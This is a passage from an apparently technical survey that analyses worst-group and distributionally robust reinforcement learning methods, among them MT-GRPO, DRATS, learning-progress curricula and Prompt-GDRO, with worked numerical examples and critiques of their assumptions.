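A separate test removed the quotas but still discarded and replaced prompts that gave no gradient. ARC's average weight rose from 0.43 to 0.63, but its share of the useful prompts fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.4%. The adaptive weights therefore only partly compensated for the missing quotas.

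The evidence for the improvement signal is mixed. Ramesh and colleagues compared it with a simpler way to prevent collapse, which pulls the $\xi_g$ towards zero and uses only the rewards. With three tasks and a strong enough pull, the simpler method had about the same worst-task accuracy and a higher average, although it did worse on ARC. With nine tasks, the improvement signal was better, and the strong pull that worked with three tasks did worse than DAPO on the worst task. The best λ varied from 0.2 to 1.2 across the experiments, so a developer would have to tune it for each new mixture.

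A task that the policy can never solve can still fill its quota with prompts that train the policy only in formatting. On the puzzles, a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1. In the nine-task experiment, the filter kept any prompt whose answers earned different rewards, even if every answer was wrong. Suppose seven wrong answers have the correct format and one does not. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65, the same as if seven answers were correct and one was wrong.

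The three-task experiment used 72 rollouts per prompt and a stricter filter, which required at least one correct and one wrong answer. With 72 rollouts, even a prompt with a 5% success rate gives a gradient 97.5% of the time. The filter still removed many ARC prompts, which suggests that the model solved many of them almost always or almost never, so more rollouts would help little.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. It makes the policy robust across the tasks in the training mixture, but not to new tasks. It also relies on rewards that a program can check, and they leave open how well the weights would work where nobody can verify the answers.

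### When the worst group cannot improve

All these methods assume that extra weight can help the worst group. Suppose ten tasks have a target success rate of 100%. The policy succeeds 90% of the time on nine of them, so their gaps are 0.1. The tenth is impossible, perhaps because its answer key is wrong, so its gap is 1. Softmax weights with η = 5 give the impossible task

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + 9e^{0.5}} = \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 14.8} = 0.91.$$

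Nearly all of the training goes to the one task on which the policy can't improve. Each of the other nine tasks gets about 1%, even though the policy could still improve on them.

Changing the temperature doesn't solve this. With η = 1, the impossible task gets 21%, but a hard task that the policy could learn with more practice would also get 21% if its gap were 1.

The difficulty comes from the objective as well as the algorithm. If one group's gap is 1 whatever the policy does, then the largest gap is 1 for every policy, and strict worst-group training gives no basis for choosing between policies. The guarantee from the game argument still holds, but even a policy that has learned nothing satisfies it.

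With a quota sampler, the impossible task also uses up the computing budget. If every rollout on that task earns exactly zero, then under the settings of the nine-task experiment (a batch of 256, 8 rollouts per prompt and two extra rounds), its quota is 233 prompts. Because none of its prompts gives a gradient, the sampler also multiplies its weight by the maximum factor of 5, so it gets over 96% of the first 768 prompts and an even larger share of each extra round. After 2,304 prompts and 18,432 rollouts, the batch would contain fewer than 30 useful prompts, all from the other nine tasks. DAPO with equal weights would discard the impossible task's prompts and fill the batch from the rest, so the same filter that makes it neglect hard tasks also keeps it from wasting much computation on impossible ones.

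None of the MT-GRPO experiments tests this case. The worst task in each reached at least 37% accuracy, so the policy could learn something on every task.

Michel and colleagues show the problem in a small supervised example. Each task is a point in a plane, and its loss is the squared distance between that point and the model's output. Most of the points lie close together, but one is far away, surrounded by a region that the output cannot enter. Worst-task training moves the output to the edge of that region and stops, although the output could move along the edge, closer to the other points, without increasing the loss on the distant one.

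The proposed remedy, Lookahead-DRO, chooses the task weights that would minimise the worst task's loss after the next gradient step. If several choices are equally good, it takes the one closest to equal weights. When the worst task has a gradient of zero and no other task's training affects it, every choice is equally good, so all tasks get the same weight and training continues. In the example, the method did as well as possible on the distant point and much better on the others.

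This works only when the gradient is exactly zero. If the worst task's gradient is tiny but nonzero, training on that task is again the best way to lower the worst loss by a minute amount, so the exact method puts all the weight back on it. Michel and colleagues reduce this effect in practice by adjusting the weights gradually. They also had to estimate how the tasks' gradients interact, which requires computing every task's gradient from time to time.

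### Reward, improvement and learning progress

Another family of methods uses learning progress, which is how fast performance on a task is changing. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) recommends practising most on the tasks where progress is fastest. MT-GRPO's improvement term has the opposite sign, so it takes weight away from tasks that are improving.

The table compares the signals on four tasks. For simplicity, it measures improvement by the change in success rate instead of the change in the GRPO objective.

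| Task | Success rate before and after an update | Improvement | Absolute learning progress | MT-GRPO's score, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak but learning | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Getting worse | 0.80 → 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Mastered | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Task with most weight | Impossible (lowest) | Getting worse (lowest) | Weak and getting worse (highest) | Impossible (lowest) |

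Absolute reward creates the unsolvable-group problem, because an impossible task always has the lowest reward. Adding improvement to the measure makes the problem worse, because the weak task loses weight for making progress. Using softmax weights with η = 5 and λ = 1, the impossible task's share of the two tasks' combined weight rises from 73% with reward alone to 82% with improvement added.

Lowering λ does not help much. The impossible task scores zero for any λ, and every other task scores above zero unless it is getting worse. Since MT-GRPO's weights accumulate over time, the task with the lowest score keeps gaining weight. A decline on the neglected tasks could restore their weight, but prompts without a gradient don't change the policy, so there may be no decline to detect. Lowering λ to 0.1 would also give the mastered task more weight than the weak one, because the mastered task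 would score 0.095 and the weak one 0.12.

Choosing tasks by learning progress avoids impossible ones, because performance on them never changes. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) tested this with a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk over stumps. Their method, ALP-GMM, compares the reward on each new track with the reward on the most similar earlier track, and samples more tracks from regions where the difference is large. It counts declines as well as gains, to detect when the robot forgets a skill. It picks 20% of the tracks at random.

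They then raised the maximum stump height, which added more tracks that the robot could not possibly cross. The table shows the percentage of the original test tracks that the robot had mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs.

| Method | Height up to 3 | Height up to 4 | Height up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| RIAC, an older learning-progress method | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
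| Random tracks | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

ALP-GMM kept most of its performance but RIAC lost about a third, so measuring learning progress doesn't guarantee that a method will keep its performance. The test counts how many tracks the robot mastered, not how it did on the worst ones, so a method could score well by giving up on hard tracks that were learnable.

That risk is real, because a task that the policy cannot learn yet also shows no progress. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) gives the example of a learner that has to make progress on task A before it can start on task B. At first the learner scores zero on both, so a method based on learning progress samples them equally and wastes half of its time on B. Later, when the learner has almost mastered A, small changes in its score on A still count as progress, while B shows none. The paper's solution requires the developer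 to know which tasks prepare the learner for which others.

Noise is another problem. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a task has a constant success rate of $p$, the rewards from two attempts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. A yes-or-no question that the policy can only guess therefore shows an average apparent progress of 0.5, even though the policy learns nothing. The average absolute advantage has the same flaw, since it is highest at a success rate of 50%. Portelas and colleagues raise this objection to methods that look for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the learner can get stuck on those tasks too. Averaging over many attempts removes most of the noise from learning progress but makes it react more slowly. It does not help with the absolute advantage, which stays high on tasks where the policy guesses.

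A signal that measures how much better the policy could do on each group would avoid ranking either the impossible task or the guessing game as worst. Return gaps with realistic targets and environment regret both measure this, but they require the developer to know or estimate the best return any policy could achieve on each group.

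## Reweighting updates or collecting more data

A method can apply its group weights in two ways. It can collect the same amount of data from every group and multiply each group's gradient by its weight, or it can collect data from each group in proportion to its weight. Both give the same update on average, but in reinforcement learning the choice affects how noisy the update is and which episodes the policy learns from.

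### The same average gradient with different noise

We want to estimate the weighted gradient $\sum_g q_g \nabla J_g$ from $N$ episodes spread over $m$ tasks. Suppose that one episode of task $g$ gives an estimate of $\nabla J_g$ with variance σ², the same for every task.

If every task gets $N/m$ episodes and the method multiplies each task's average gradient by $q_g$, the variance is

$$\sum_g q_g^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{N/m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\; m \sum_g q_g^2.$$

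If task $g$ gets $N q_g$ episodes instead, the variance is

$$\sum_g q_g^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{N q_g} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

With ten tasks, one weighted 0.55 and nine weighted 0.05, the factor $m\sum_g q_g^2$ is 10 × (0.3025 + 0.0225) = 3.25. Collecting equally from every task therefore takes 3.25 times as many episodes as collecting in proportion to the weights to estimate the gradient equally well. The factor is 1 for equal weights and rises to $m$ when one task has all the weight, because episodes from the other tasks then contribute nothing to the estimate.

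A developer can also choose the two separately. If a fraction $p_g$ of the episodes comes from task $g$, multiplying its gradients by $q_g/p_g$ gives the objective with weights $q$, whatever $p$ is. For the ten tasks above:

| Episodes collected | Multiplier on the gradient | Weights in the objective | Variance, in units of σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | None | Equal | 1 |
| Equally | 5.5 for one task, 0.5 for the rest | $q$ | 3.25 |
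| In proportion to $q$ | None | $q$ | 1 |
| In proportion to $q$ | 0.18 for one task, 2 for the rest | Equal | 1.82 |

Large multipliers can also make individual steps unstable. On a quadratic loss with curvature 1 and a step size of 0.5, an ordinary step halves the distance to the minimum. The same step multiplied by 5.5 overshoots and lands 1.75 times as far away on the other side. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) uses dynamical stability to explain why resampling does better in practice, although the two methods are statistically equivalent. Its experiments cover regression, classification and off-policy prediction.

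The figure of 3.25 depends on the tasks having equal variances. In general, the variance is lowest when the number of episodes for task $g$ is proportional to $q_g \sigma_g$, where $\sigma_g$ is that task's standard deviation. If the heavily weighted task's standard deviation is less than about 0.3 times that of the others, equal collection with reweighting is less noisy than collecting episodes in proportion to $q_g$.

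This can easily happen on a task that the policy almost always fails, because nearly every episode gives a gradient of zero. But low variance doesn't help there. Suppose a batch has 1,000 episodes and the policy succeeds on the hard task 0.5% of the time. Equal collection gives the task 100 episodes, with a 39% chance that at least one succeeds. Collecting in proportion to the weights gives it 550 episodes and raises the chance to 94%. If no episode succeeds, the task's gradient may be zero, in which case reweighting it by 5.5 has no effect.

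### How DRATS allocates practice

Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling (DRATS), the method of Corrado and colleagues, uses the weights as sampling probabilities. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a task according to the current probabilities and run one episode. Repeat until the batch is full.
2. Average the returns for each task to get an estimate $\hat J_i$, and update the task's target return if necessary.
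3. Compute the normalised return gap $\hat g_i = (J_i^{\text{ref}} - \hat J_i)/(J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i^{\text{rand}})$, where $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the target and $J_i^{\text{rand}}$ the return of a random policy.
4. Move the probabilities part of the way towards the softmax of $\eta \hat g_i$.
5. Raise any probability below a fixed floor to the floor, and scale down the others.
6. Update the policy with an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced.

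Normalising the gaps puts tasks with different reward scales on a common range, from roughly 0 when the policy reaches a task's target to roughly 1 when it acts at random. With η = 8 and ten tasks, if one task's gap is 0.3 larger than the other nine, which are equal, its softmax weight is 0.55. DRATS moves the task's probability towards this weight gradually. With the step size that Corrado and colleagues use on their robot benchmarks, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48 over three rounds.

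They also normalise advantages within each task. If one task has returns near 10 and another has returns of 0 or 1, even a success on the second task falls below the average over both, so an update based on that average could make successful actions less likely. Every method in their comparison normalises per task.

The targets are harder to set. The ideal target is the best return any policy can achieve on the task, but developers rarely know this, so DRATS uses the highest return observed so far. This can fail when learning stalls. If the policy is stuck at a return of 1,000 and the highest return observed is 1,020, the gap is close to zero and the task looks solved, even if a better policy could reach 5,000.

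When a task has a clear notion of success, DRATS therefore starts with an optimistic target, the maximum reward per step times the maximum episode length. It switches to the highest observed return once the success rate exceeds a threshold such as 50%. For the robot-arm tasks described below, the initial target is 5,000. If the best possible return were 3,700 and the target never changed, a perfect policy would still have a gap of about 0.26, which at η = 8 would multiply the task's softmax weight by eight. The unsolvable-group problem recurs for impossible tasks, because they never reach the success threshold and so keep their optimistic target and a gap near 1.

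### Results on simulated robots

Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with four other ways of choosing tasks:

- Uniform sampling.
- Learning Progress, which favours tasks whose return has changed most since the last update.
- Learning Potential, which favours tasks where the policy's value estimates are furthest off.
- Hard First, which practises on a few unsolved tasks with the lowest returns and replaces each one when its return passes a threshold.

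In MuJoCo6, six simulated bodies must learn to move. The methods differed only on the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, and over 20 random seeds DRATS was the only method to solve both. It gave Ant 40% to 70% of the episodes for the first 50 million timesteps. The baselines made no progress on Ant. The paper reports that they gave it about 30% of episodes, which cannot be right for uniform sampling, since each of the six tasks would get 17%. Hard First and Learning Potential succeeded on the Humanoid by giving it 25% to 35% of episodes. Learning Progress was slower than uniform sampling because the Humanoid's return rose slowly and the method therefore sampled it less.

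It isn't clear why DRATS kept training on Ant, because MuJoCo6 has no success criterion and the target is the highest return observed. If that return came from a single lucky episode, the average return can stay well below it even after learning plateaus, so the gap persists. In that case, part of DRATS's success here is due to the variability of Ant's returns.

MetaWorld is a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, with a ten-task version (MT10) and a 50-task version (MT50). On MT10, the differences came mostly from picking up and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting a peg. On these tasks, DRATS passed uniform sampling's final returns within 6 million timesteps (60 batches). On MT50, DRATS trained two to three times as much as the baselines on hard tasks such as disassembly, and ended with much higher returns on them. Learning Progress and Learning Potential did no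 better than uniform sampling there. Learning Progress also finished slightly lower on some easy tasks, because it trains less on a task once the learning curve flattens. On a button-pressing task, for example, it reached about 3,500, while the other baselines reached 3,700.

DRATS had the highest average return on all three benchmarks, and the gain came from improvement on the worst tasks. It also helped when combined with two network architectures designed for multi-task learning.

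The baselines' settings are less clear. For Learning Progress on MT10, the text gives η = 12 but the table gives η = 8. Corrado and colleagues searched over settings only on MuJoCo6, because the MetaWorld experiments needed a lot of compute. They gave Hard First one advantage by choosing its thresholds from DRATS's learning curves.

### Testing sampling against reweighting

To separate the two uses of the weights, Corrado and colleagues built a variant that samples tasks uniformly and multiplies each task's return by its DRATS weight. They tested it over 50 seeds in the four-task Gridworld described earlier. The variant needed much more data than DRATS and was even slower than uniform sampling without the weights. They attribute this to the lower weights on the easy tasks, which made the agent learn those tasks more slowly and left it with less to carry over to the hard ones.

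They also measured how many episodes each task needs for an accurate gradient estimate. To reach a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the true gradient, the four tasks need data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. Reaching that similarity on every task takes 8.5 units of data if each task gets only what it needs, but 16 units if all four get the same amount.

The comparison supports sampling over reweighting for the same objective, at least in a small problem. It does not show how much of DRATS's advantage over uniform sampling comes from better gradients, because DRATS also changes the objective. Corrado and colleagues say that DRATS leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but this is true only relative to reweighting with the same $q$. The missing experiment is the last row of the table above, which collects data in proportion to $q$ and then divides the extra weight back out. If that did as well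 as DRATS, the benefit would come from the data rather than from worst-group training.

Further Gridworld tests varied the two main settings, η and the step size for the sampling probabilities. Learning was almost equally fast for η between 2 and 16. Smaller steps were always better, down to the smallest tested.

### The convergence theorem and its premise

Suppose that there are $k$ tasks, that all gaps lie between 0 and $M$, and that the policy learner's online regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$ for every sequence of task weights. Corrado and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings,

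$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T g_i(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_i g_i(\theta) + \epsilon \qquad \text{for} \qquad T \ge \frac{4\,(G\sqrt{2\log k} + C)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $G = M + (1 + \max(\eta M, \log k))/\eta$ and $\eta = 2\log k/\epsilon$. As in the other game arguments, this bounds an average over all the policies from training, not the final one.

The settings in the theorem are far from those in the experiments. For ten tasks, gaps between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires η = 46 and about 7,500 rounds, even if $C$ is negligible. The penalty on uneven weights contributes an error of $(\log k)/\eta$, which is 0.29 at the η = 8 used for MT10 and 1.3 at the η = 3 used for MT50. The MT50 error is larger than any possible gap, so the bound gives no useful guarantee there. The proof also assumes that the adversary receives every task's exact gap in every round, whereas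 DRATS estimates the gaps from however many episodes it has collected.

The low-regret premise is a bigger problem because, as noted earlier, REINFORCE need not satisfy it when the losses are not convex. The premise can fail even with a single task. Suppose two left turns earn 0.4, two right turns earn 0.6, one of each earns nothing, and a limited network turns left with the same probability $p$ at both junctions. Its expected return is $0.4p^2 + 0.6(1-p)^2$, which rises with $p$ whenever $p$ is above 0.6. Small gradient steps from $p = 0.8$ therefore lead to $p = 1$, where the policy earns 0.4 in every round although 0.6 was available. Its regret then grows by 0.2 per round and eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{T}$.

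The MuJoCo6 results point the same way. Under uniform sampling, the task weights never changed and the policy never made progress on Ant, yet DRATS found a policy that solved it. The regret of the uniformly trained policy must therefore have kept growing for as long as training lasted. (These runs used PPO, a more data-efficient relative of REINFORCE.)

### Starved groups and sampling floors

Sampling more from the groups that are doing badly leaves little data for the groups that are doing well. This makes it harder to measure the policy's current return on the latter, which takes new episodes because the stored ones came from older policies. It is less of a problem in supervised learning, where a developer can recompute a group's loss on stored examples at any time.

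Suppose that nine of ten tasks are at their targets and the tenth has a gap of 0.9. With η = 8 and no floor, each mastered task has a softmax weight of 0.0007. At the MT10 setting of 200 episodes per batch, the policy tries each mastered task about once every seven batches. Collecting five episodes of a mastered task takes about 34 batches, and the policy changes after every batch. If an update meant for the hard task damages a mastered one, the mastered task's return estimate is noisy and out of date, so the damage may go undetected for a long time.

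This kind of sampling also takes longer to correct an estimate that makes a task look better than it is. A task that looks worse than it is gets more episodes, which soon correct the estimate, but one that looks better gets fewer, so the error persists and can hide a failing group.

A sampling floor limits the delay. Corrado and colleagues set it at $1/(4k)$ outside the Gridworld, which is 2.5% for ten tasks, so a task at the floor gets about five episodes in a batch of 200. Five episodes still give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of 22 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. But five batches give about 25 episodes, whereas without the floor they would usually give one or none.

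The floor reduces practice on the worst task. If the nine other tasks are at the floor, they take 45 of the 200 episodes and leave at most 155 for the worst one. A floor of $1/(4k)$ reserves at most a quarter of the data, however many tasks there are. A floor of 5% for ten tasks would reserve half.

The Hard First results show that a floor can be too low for the agent to keep a skill. On MT10, the method concentrates practice on three tasks at a time and leaves the other seven at the floor. Each active task gets about 55 episodes per batch, which drops to about five once the task passes its threshold. Corrado and colleagues report that performance on the hard tasks then collapsed, the agent had to relearn them, and the learning curves rose and fell repeatedly. They saw the same on several MT50 tasks, including bin-picking and basketball. Because the floor kept supplying measurements, the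 method returned to these tasks, but giving each one 2.5% of the practice didn't stop the shared network from forgetting them.

This test is not quite fair to SMT, the scheduler behind Hard First. SMT was designed for algorithms that store old episodes and keep learning from them, which protects inactive tasks. In the on-policy version, a task without new episodes has no influence on the update. The experiments also don't vary the floor, so they don't show what level would have been enough to prevent the collapse. DRATS avoided the collapse on MT10 with the same floor, probably because its probabilities fall gradually as a gap closes and rise again as soon as the measured gap reopens.

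Missing data can also make DRATS give too much weight to a mastered task. If a batch contains no episodes of a task, the implementation records a return of zero, so a mastered task appears to have a gap of about 1. With a sampling floor of 2%, the value used in Gridworld, a task at the floor would be absent from two thirds of batches of 20 episodes. If the probabilities jump straight to the softmax with η = 8, one such error multiplies the task's weight by almost 3,000 relative to other mastered tasks. With steps a hundredth of that size, the factor is 1.08, which helps to explain why small steps worked best. Keeping the last real estimate would avoid the error but could miss a real decline in performance.

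### States that the policy never visits

A floor guarantees that the policy practises on every task, but the policy may still never reach some states within a task. A delivery robot that has learned to avoid a ramp can complete thousands of deliveries in a building without collecting any data about the ramp. Reweighting cannot supply the missing data. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), which applies distributionally robust optimisation to exploration, describes the usual method as attaching adversarial weights to samples already in the training set.

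The robot could at least choose to try the ramp. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, study a harder case, in which no policy can reach the states that matter. The agent practises in a single training environment but must do well in the worst environment nearby. For each state and action, the adversary may move up to a fraction ρ of the probability from some next states to others. (This limit is the total-variation distance.)

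Their counterexample has two states. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. In the training environment, it starts in the good state and always stays there. In the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability, say, 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and episodes last three steps. The adversary can then send the agent to the bad state with probability 0.1 after the first step, and choosing the wrong action there lowers the worst-case return by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

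No amount of training reveals which action is better, so an agent that guesses still loses 0.02 per episode on average after a million episodes. Lu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, the total loss in such problems can grow in proportion to the product of ρ, the episode length and the number of episodes. Making the bad state reachable in principle doesn't help much. If the agent reaches it with probability $2^{-H}$ per episode and $H$ is 30, one visit takes about a billion episodes on average.

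### Simulators that can start anywhere

The difficulty disappears if the developer can place the agent in any state and try any action. A hundred trials of each action in the bad state would almost certainly show which one is better. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) work out how many samples robust learning needs with this kind of access. For total-variation distance, it never needs more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, up to logarithmic factors, and for larger distances it needs fewer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.5, it needs about one-fiftieth as many. One reason is that a strong adversary can undo the agent's gains at any step, so an action's effects matter for a shorter time. For chi-squared divergence, robust learning can need far more samples than ordinary learning.

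The same robust problem can therefore be easier than ordinary learning or impossible, depending only on how the developer collects data. In many simulators, a developer can start episodes in chosen states, including ones the policy avoids, but this usually can't be done with real buildings or real users.

### An assumption that restores learning

Without such a simulator, Lu and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the worst state has a robust value of zero. The adversary's best move is then to send the agent to a state where no action earns any reward, so the agent does not need to know how to act there.

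Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 3, each with probability 0.5, and training never reaches a third state worth 0. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worthless one, and the expected value falls from 2 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4. An agent can compute the same number using only states it has seen. It lets the adversary raise each observed probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ) = 1.25, then multiplies the resulting expected value by 1 − ρ = 0.8, which gives 0.8 × (0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 3) = 1.4.

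Under this assumption, their algorithm estimates the training environment's transition probabilities and plans for the worst case, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Its total regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. The assumption holds if the agent can break down for good and earn nothing afterwards. It also holds in their inventory model, which includes a permanent emergency state.

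Adding a worthless state to a problem that doesn't have one would formally satisfy the assumption but change the problem. In the two-state example, the adversary would send the agent to the new state instead of the bad one. Learning becomes possible only because the policy no longer has to guard against the bad state.

### Rare states under other distances

KL and chi-squared balls rule out the two-state counterexample because they don't let the adversary use a transition that never happens in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) argue in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* that rarely visited states are therefore not a problem under these distances, and give guarantees without assuming that a worthless state exists. Their chi-squared bound on the number of samples grows with the fifth power of the episode length $H$. Their KL bound contains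 a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which exceeds $10^{21}$ for five-step episodes.

By contrast, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* that the amount of data needed must grow with the supremal visitation ratio. This ratio, which they introduce, measures the mismatch between the states the learner visits in training and those that can become important in deployment. They also prove that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio is unbounded. In their simulations, the learned policies got worse as the ratio rose.

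A simple example favours He and colleagues. Suppose that at each of ten stages in an episode, the agent moves on with probability 0.1 and otherwise enters a safe state that gives a reward of 1 at the end. If it moves on at all ten stages, it chooses between two actions with rewards of 0.5 and 0. A chi-squared ball of radius 9 lets the adversary make the agent move on every time, since changing the probabilities from 0.1 and 0.9 to 1 and 0 gives a divergence of exactly 9. The worst-case return then depends entirely on the final choice, which the agent faces about once in ten billion training episodes.

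Each extra stage makes that visit ten times rarer. This is hard to reconcile with a chi-squared bound that grows only polynomially, unless some further condition excludes such chains. A developer would also struggle to check for these chains from training data, because training has hardly ever reached the states that raise the visitation ratio most.

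## Groups defined by the policy's current success rate

A developer training a language model on thousands of mathematics problems may have no useful labels for grouping them, so some methods form the groups from the policy's own results. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) groups examples partly by the model's confidence in its own responses. Panaganti and colleagues, at Tencent AI Lab, sort prompts into bins by how often the current policy solves them, then apply group DRO to the bins. These groups need no labels and are updated as the policy learns, but it is less clear what helping the worst group means.

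### Why the worst bin cannot improve

Suppose the bottom bin contains every prompt that the policy solves less than 10% of the time. The bin's average success rate stays below 10% however much the policy learns, because any prompt whose success rate reaches 10% leaves the bin.

Take 100 prompts, and suppose that training helps with 30 of them:

| Prompts | Success rate before | Success rate after |
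|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8% | 40% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all 100 | 27.8% | 37.4% |
| Average in the bottom bin | 5.6% | 2.0% |

The policy did not get worse on any prompt, yet the bottom bin's average fell by more than half. The average can also rise when the policy gets worse. If a later update lowered the success rate on the 30 prompts from 40% to 9%, they would return to the bottom bin and raise its average from 2.0% to 6.2%.

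A developer could see the real progress by counting the prompts in the bottom bin, whose number fell from 50 to 20. They could also track the 50 prompts that started there, whose average success rate rose from 5.6% to 24.8%.

This makes strict worst-group training almost meaningless for such bins. If the loss is the failure rate, the worst bin's loss stays above 0.9 until the bottom bin is empty, so one unsolvable prompt is enough to keep the loss above 0.9.

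The weights also adapt much less, because the bins always rank in the same order by failure rate. If the ten bins have average failure rates of 0.95, 0.85 and so on down to 0.05, softmax weights with η = 5 always give each bin about 1.65 times the weight of the next easier one. The method is then effectively a fixed formula that gives more weight to prompts the policy solves less often. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets weights directly from each prompt's success rate, without bins, and argues that favouring hard prompts helps most when successes are rare.

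### Sorting prompts into bins

Panaganti and colleagues group prompts by estimated pass@8, the probability of at least one success in eight attempts, rather than by the plain success rate. Each time a prompt comes up in training, their classifier records whether any of eight attempts was correct. The estimate is the average of these yes-or-no results over the prompt's recent appearances. The prompts then go into ten bins, from bin 0 (below 10%) to bin 9 (90% and above).

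A prompt changes bins only if its estimate crosses the boundary by a margin. For example, with a boundary at 0.20 and a margin of 0.02, a prompt in bin 1 moves up when its estimate passes 0.22 and moves back down only if the estimate falls below 0.18. Without the margin, chance results would keep moving prompts near a boundary back and forth.

Pass@8 can be high even for a prompt that the policy usually fails. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, pass@8 is $1-(1-p)^8$. The table converts the bins into success rates per attempt. GRPO needs both a success and a failure among a prompt's rollouts to get a gradient, so the table also gives the probability of this with four rollouts, the standard number in these experiments.

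| Bin | Pass@8 | Success rate per attempt | Chance of a gradient from four rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 10% | below 1.3% | below about 5% |
| 1–5 | 10–60% | 1.3–11% | 5–37% |
| 6–8 | 60–90% | 11–25% | 37–68% |
| 9 | 90% and above | 25% and above | up to 88%, falling to 0% for mastered prompts |

Bin 9 therefore puts a prompt that the policy fails 70% of the time together with one that it always solves.

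The bins also lag behind the policy. With about 14,100 training prompts and a batch size of 256, training visits each prompt about once every 55 steps, or about eight times by step 430. Even a window of a few visits therefore includes results from much earlier policies. After a prompt's first visit, its estimate can only be 0 or 1, which puts the prompt in the bottom or top bin.

### Prompt-GDRO

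Panaganti and colleagues propose two separate methods that share these bins. Prompt-GDRO changes how strongly each prompt affects the policy update. Each step goes as follows:

1. Average the GRPO loss over the batch's prompts in each bin.
2. Move the bin's score 12% of the way from its old value towards this average.
3. Clip the score to a fixed range and set the bin's weight to $\exp(0.65 \times \text{score})$.
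4. Multiply the advantages of every rollout in the bin by this weight, or by 15 if the weight is higher.

The smoothing in step 2 stops a single noisy batch from changing the weights much. After a lasting change in a bin's loss, its score takes about five steps to move halfway to the new level. The cap in step 4 limits how much one bin can dominate an update.

The score uses the average loss per prompt so that a bin does not gain weight just by being large. The listed settings also divide this average by the bin's share of the batch, which favours rare bins because the average already corrects for size. If two bins both have an average loss of 0.1 but make up 50% and 5% of the batch, their adjusted losses are 0.2 and 2.

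Prompt-GDRO reweights the same data that ordinary GRPO would collect, so it cannot help when all four rollouts fail, because the gradient is then zero. This happens on about 95% or more of visits to prompts in bin 0.

The group weight also multiplies GRPO's built-in weighting towards prompts of medium difficulty, noted earlier, which *MCPO* (2026) and *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) both describe. With four rollouts, a prompt that the policy solves half the time has on average about 24 times the total absolute advantage of one that it solves 1% of the time. Even if the harder prompt had a group weight of 15 and the easier one a weight of 1, the easier prompt would still have the larger weighted total on average.

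### Which prompts get the extra weight

Panaganti and colleagues describe Prompt-GDRO as favouring persistently hard groups, but report that the weight settles on bins 6 to 8. The paper is inconsistent about which bins are hard. The policy solves prompts in bin 0 least often, according to both the paper's definition and its discussion of the weights. However, bin 0 is labelled "solved tasks" in one figure caption, and the highest bins are described as the hardest in another.

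Going by the definition, the method puts most weight on prompts that the policy usually solves at least once in eight attempts, although each attempt fails 75% to 89% of the time. These prompts are sensible to practise on because they often give a gradient and leave plenty of room for improvement, but they are not the worst group.

It is also unclear how the method arrives at these bins. The loss in step 1 is the negated GRPO objective plus a small penalty for moving away from the original model. As discussed earlier, the objective averages zero on fresh rollouts however well the policy does, which leaves only the penalty, 0.001 times a KL divergence. For one bin to get twice the weight of another, their scores must differ by about 1.07, so their KL divergences would have to differ by more than 1,000. Without the division by bin share, the weights would therefore be almost equal.

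The theoretical appendix mentions the negative of the average reward as another possible loss. Rewards are 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so this loss would be close to 1 in bin 0, between 0.5 and 0.8 in bins 6 to 8, and −1 for mastered prompts. The weights would then be about 1.9, 1.5 and 0.5. This loss is a reasonable measure of performance, but it gives the most weight to bin 0.

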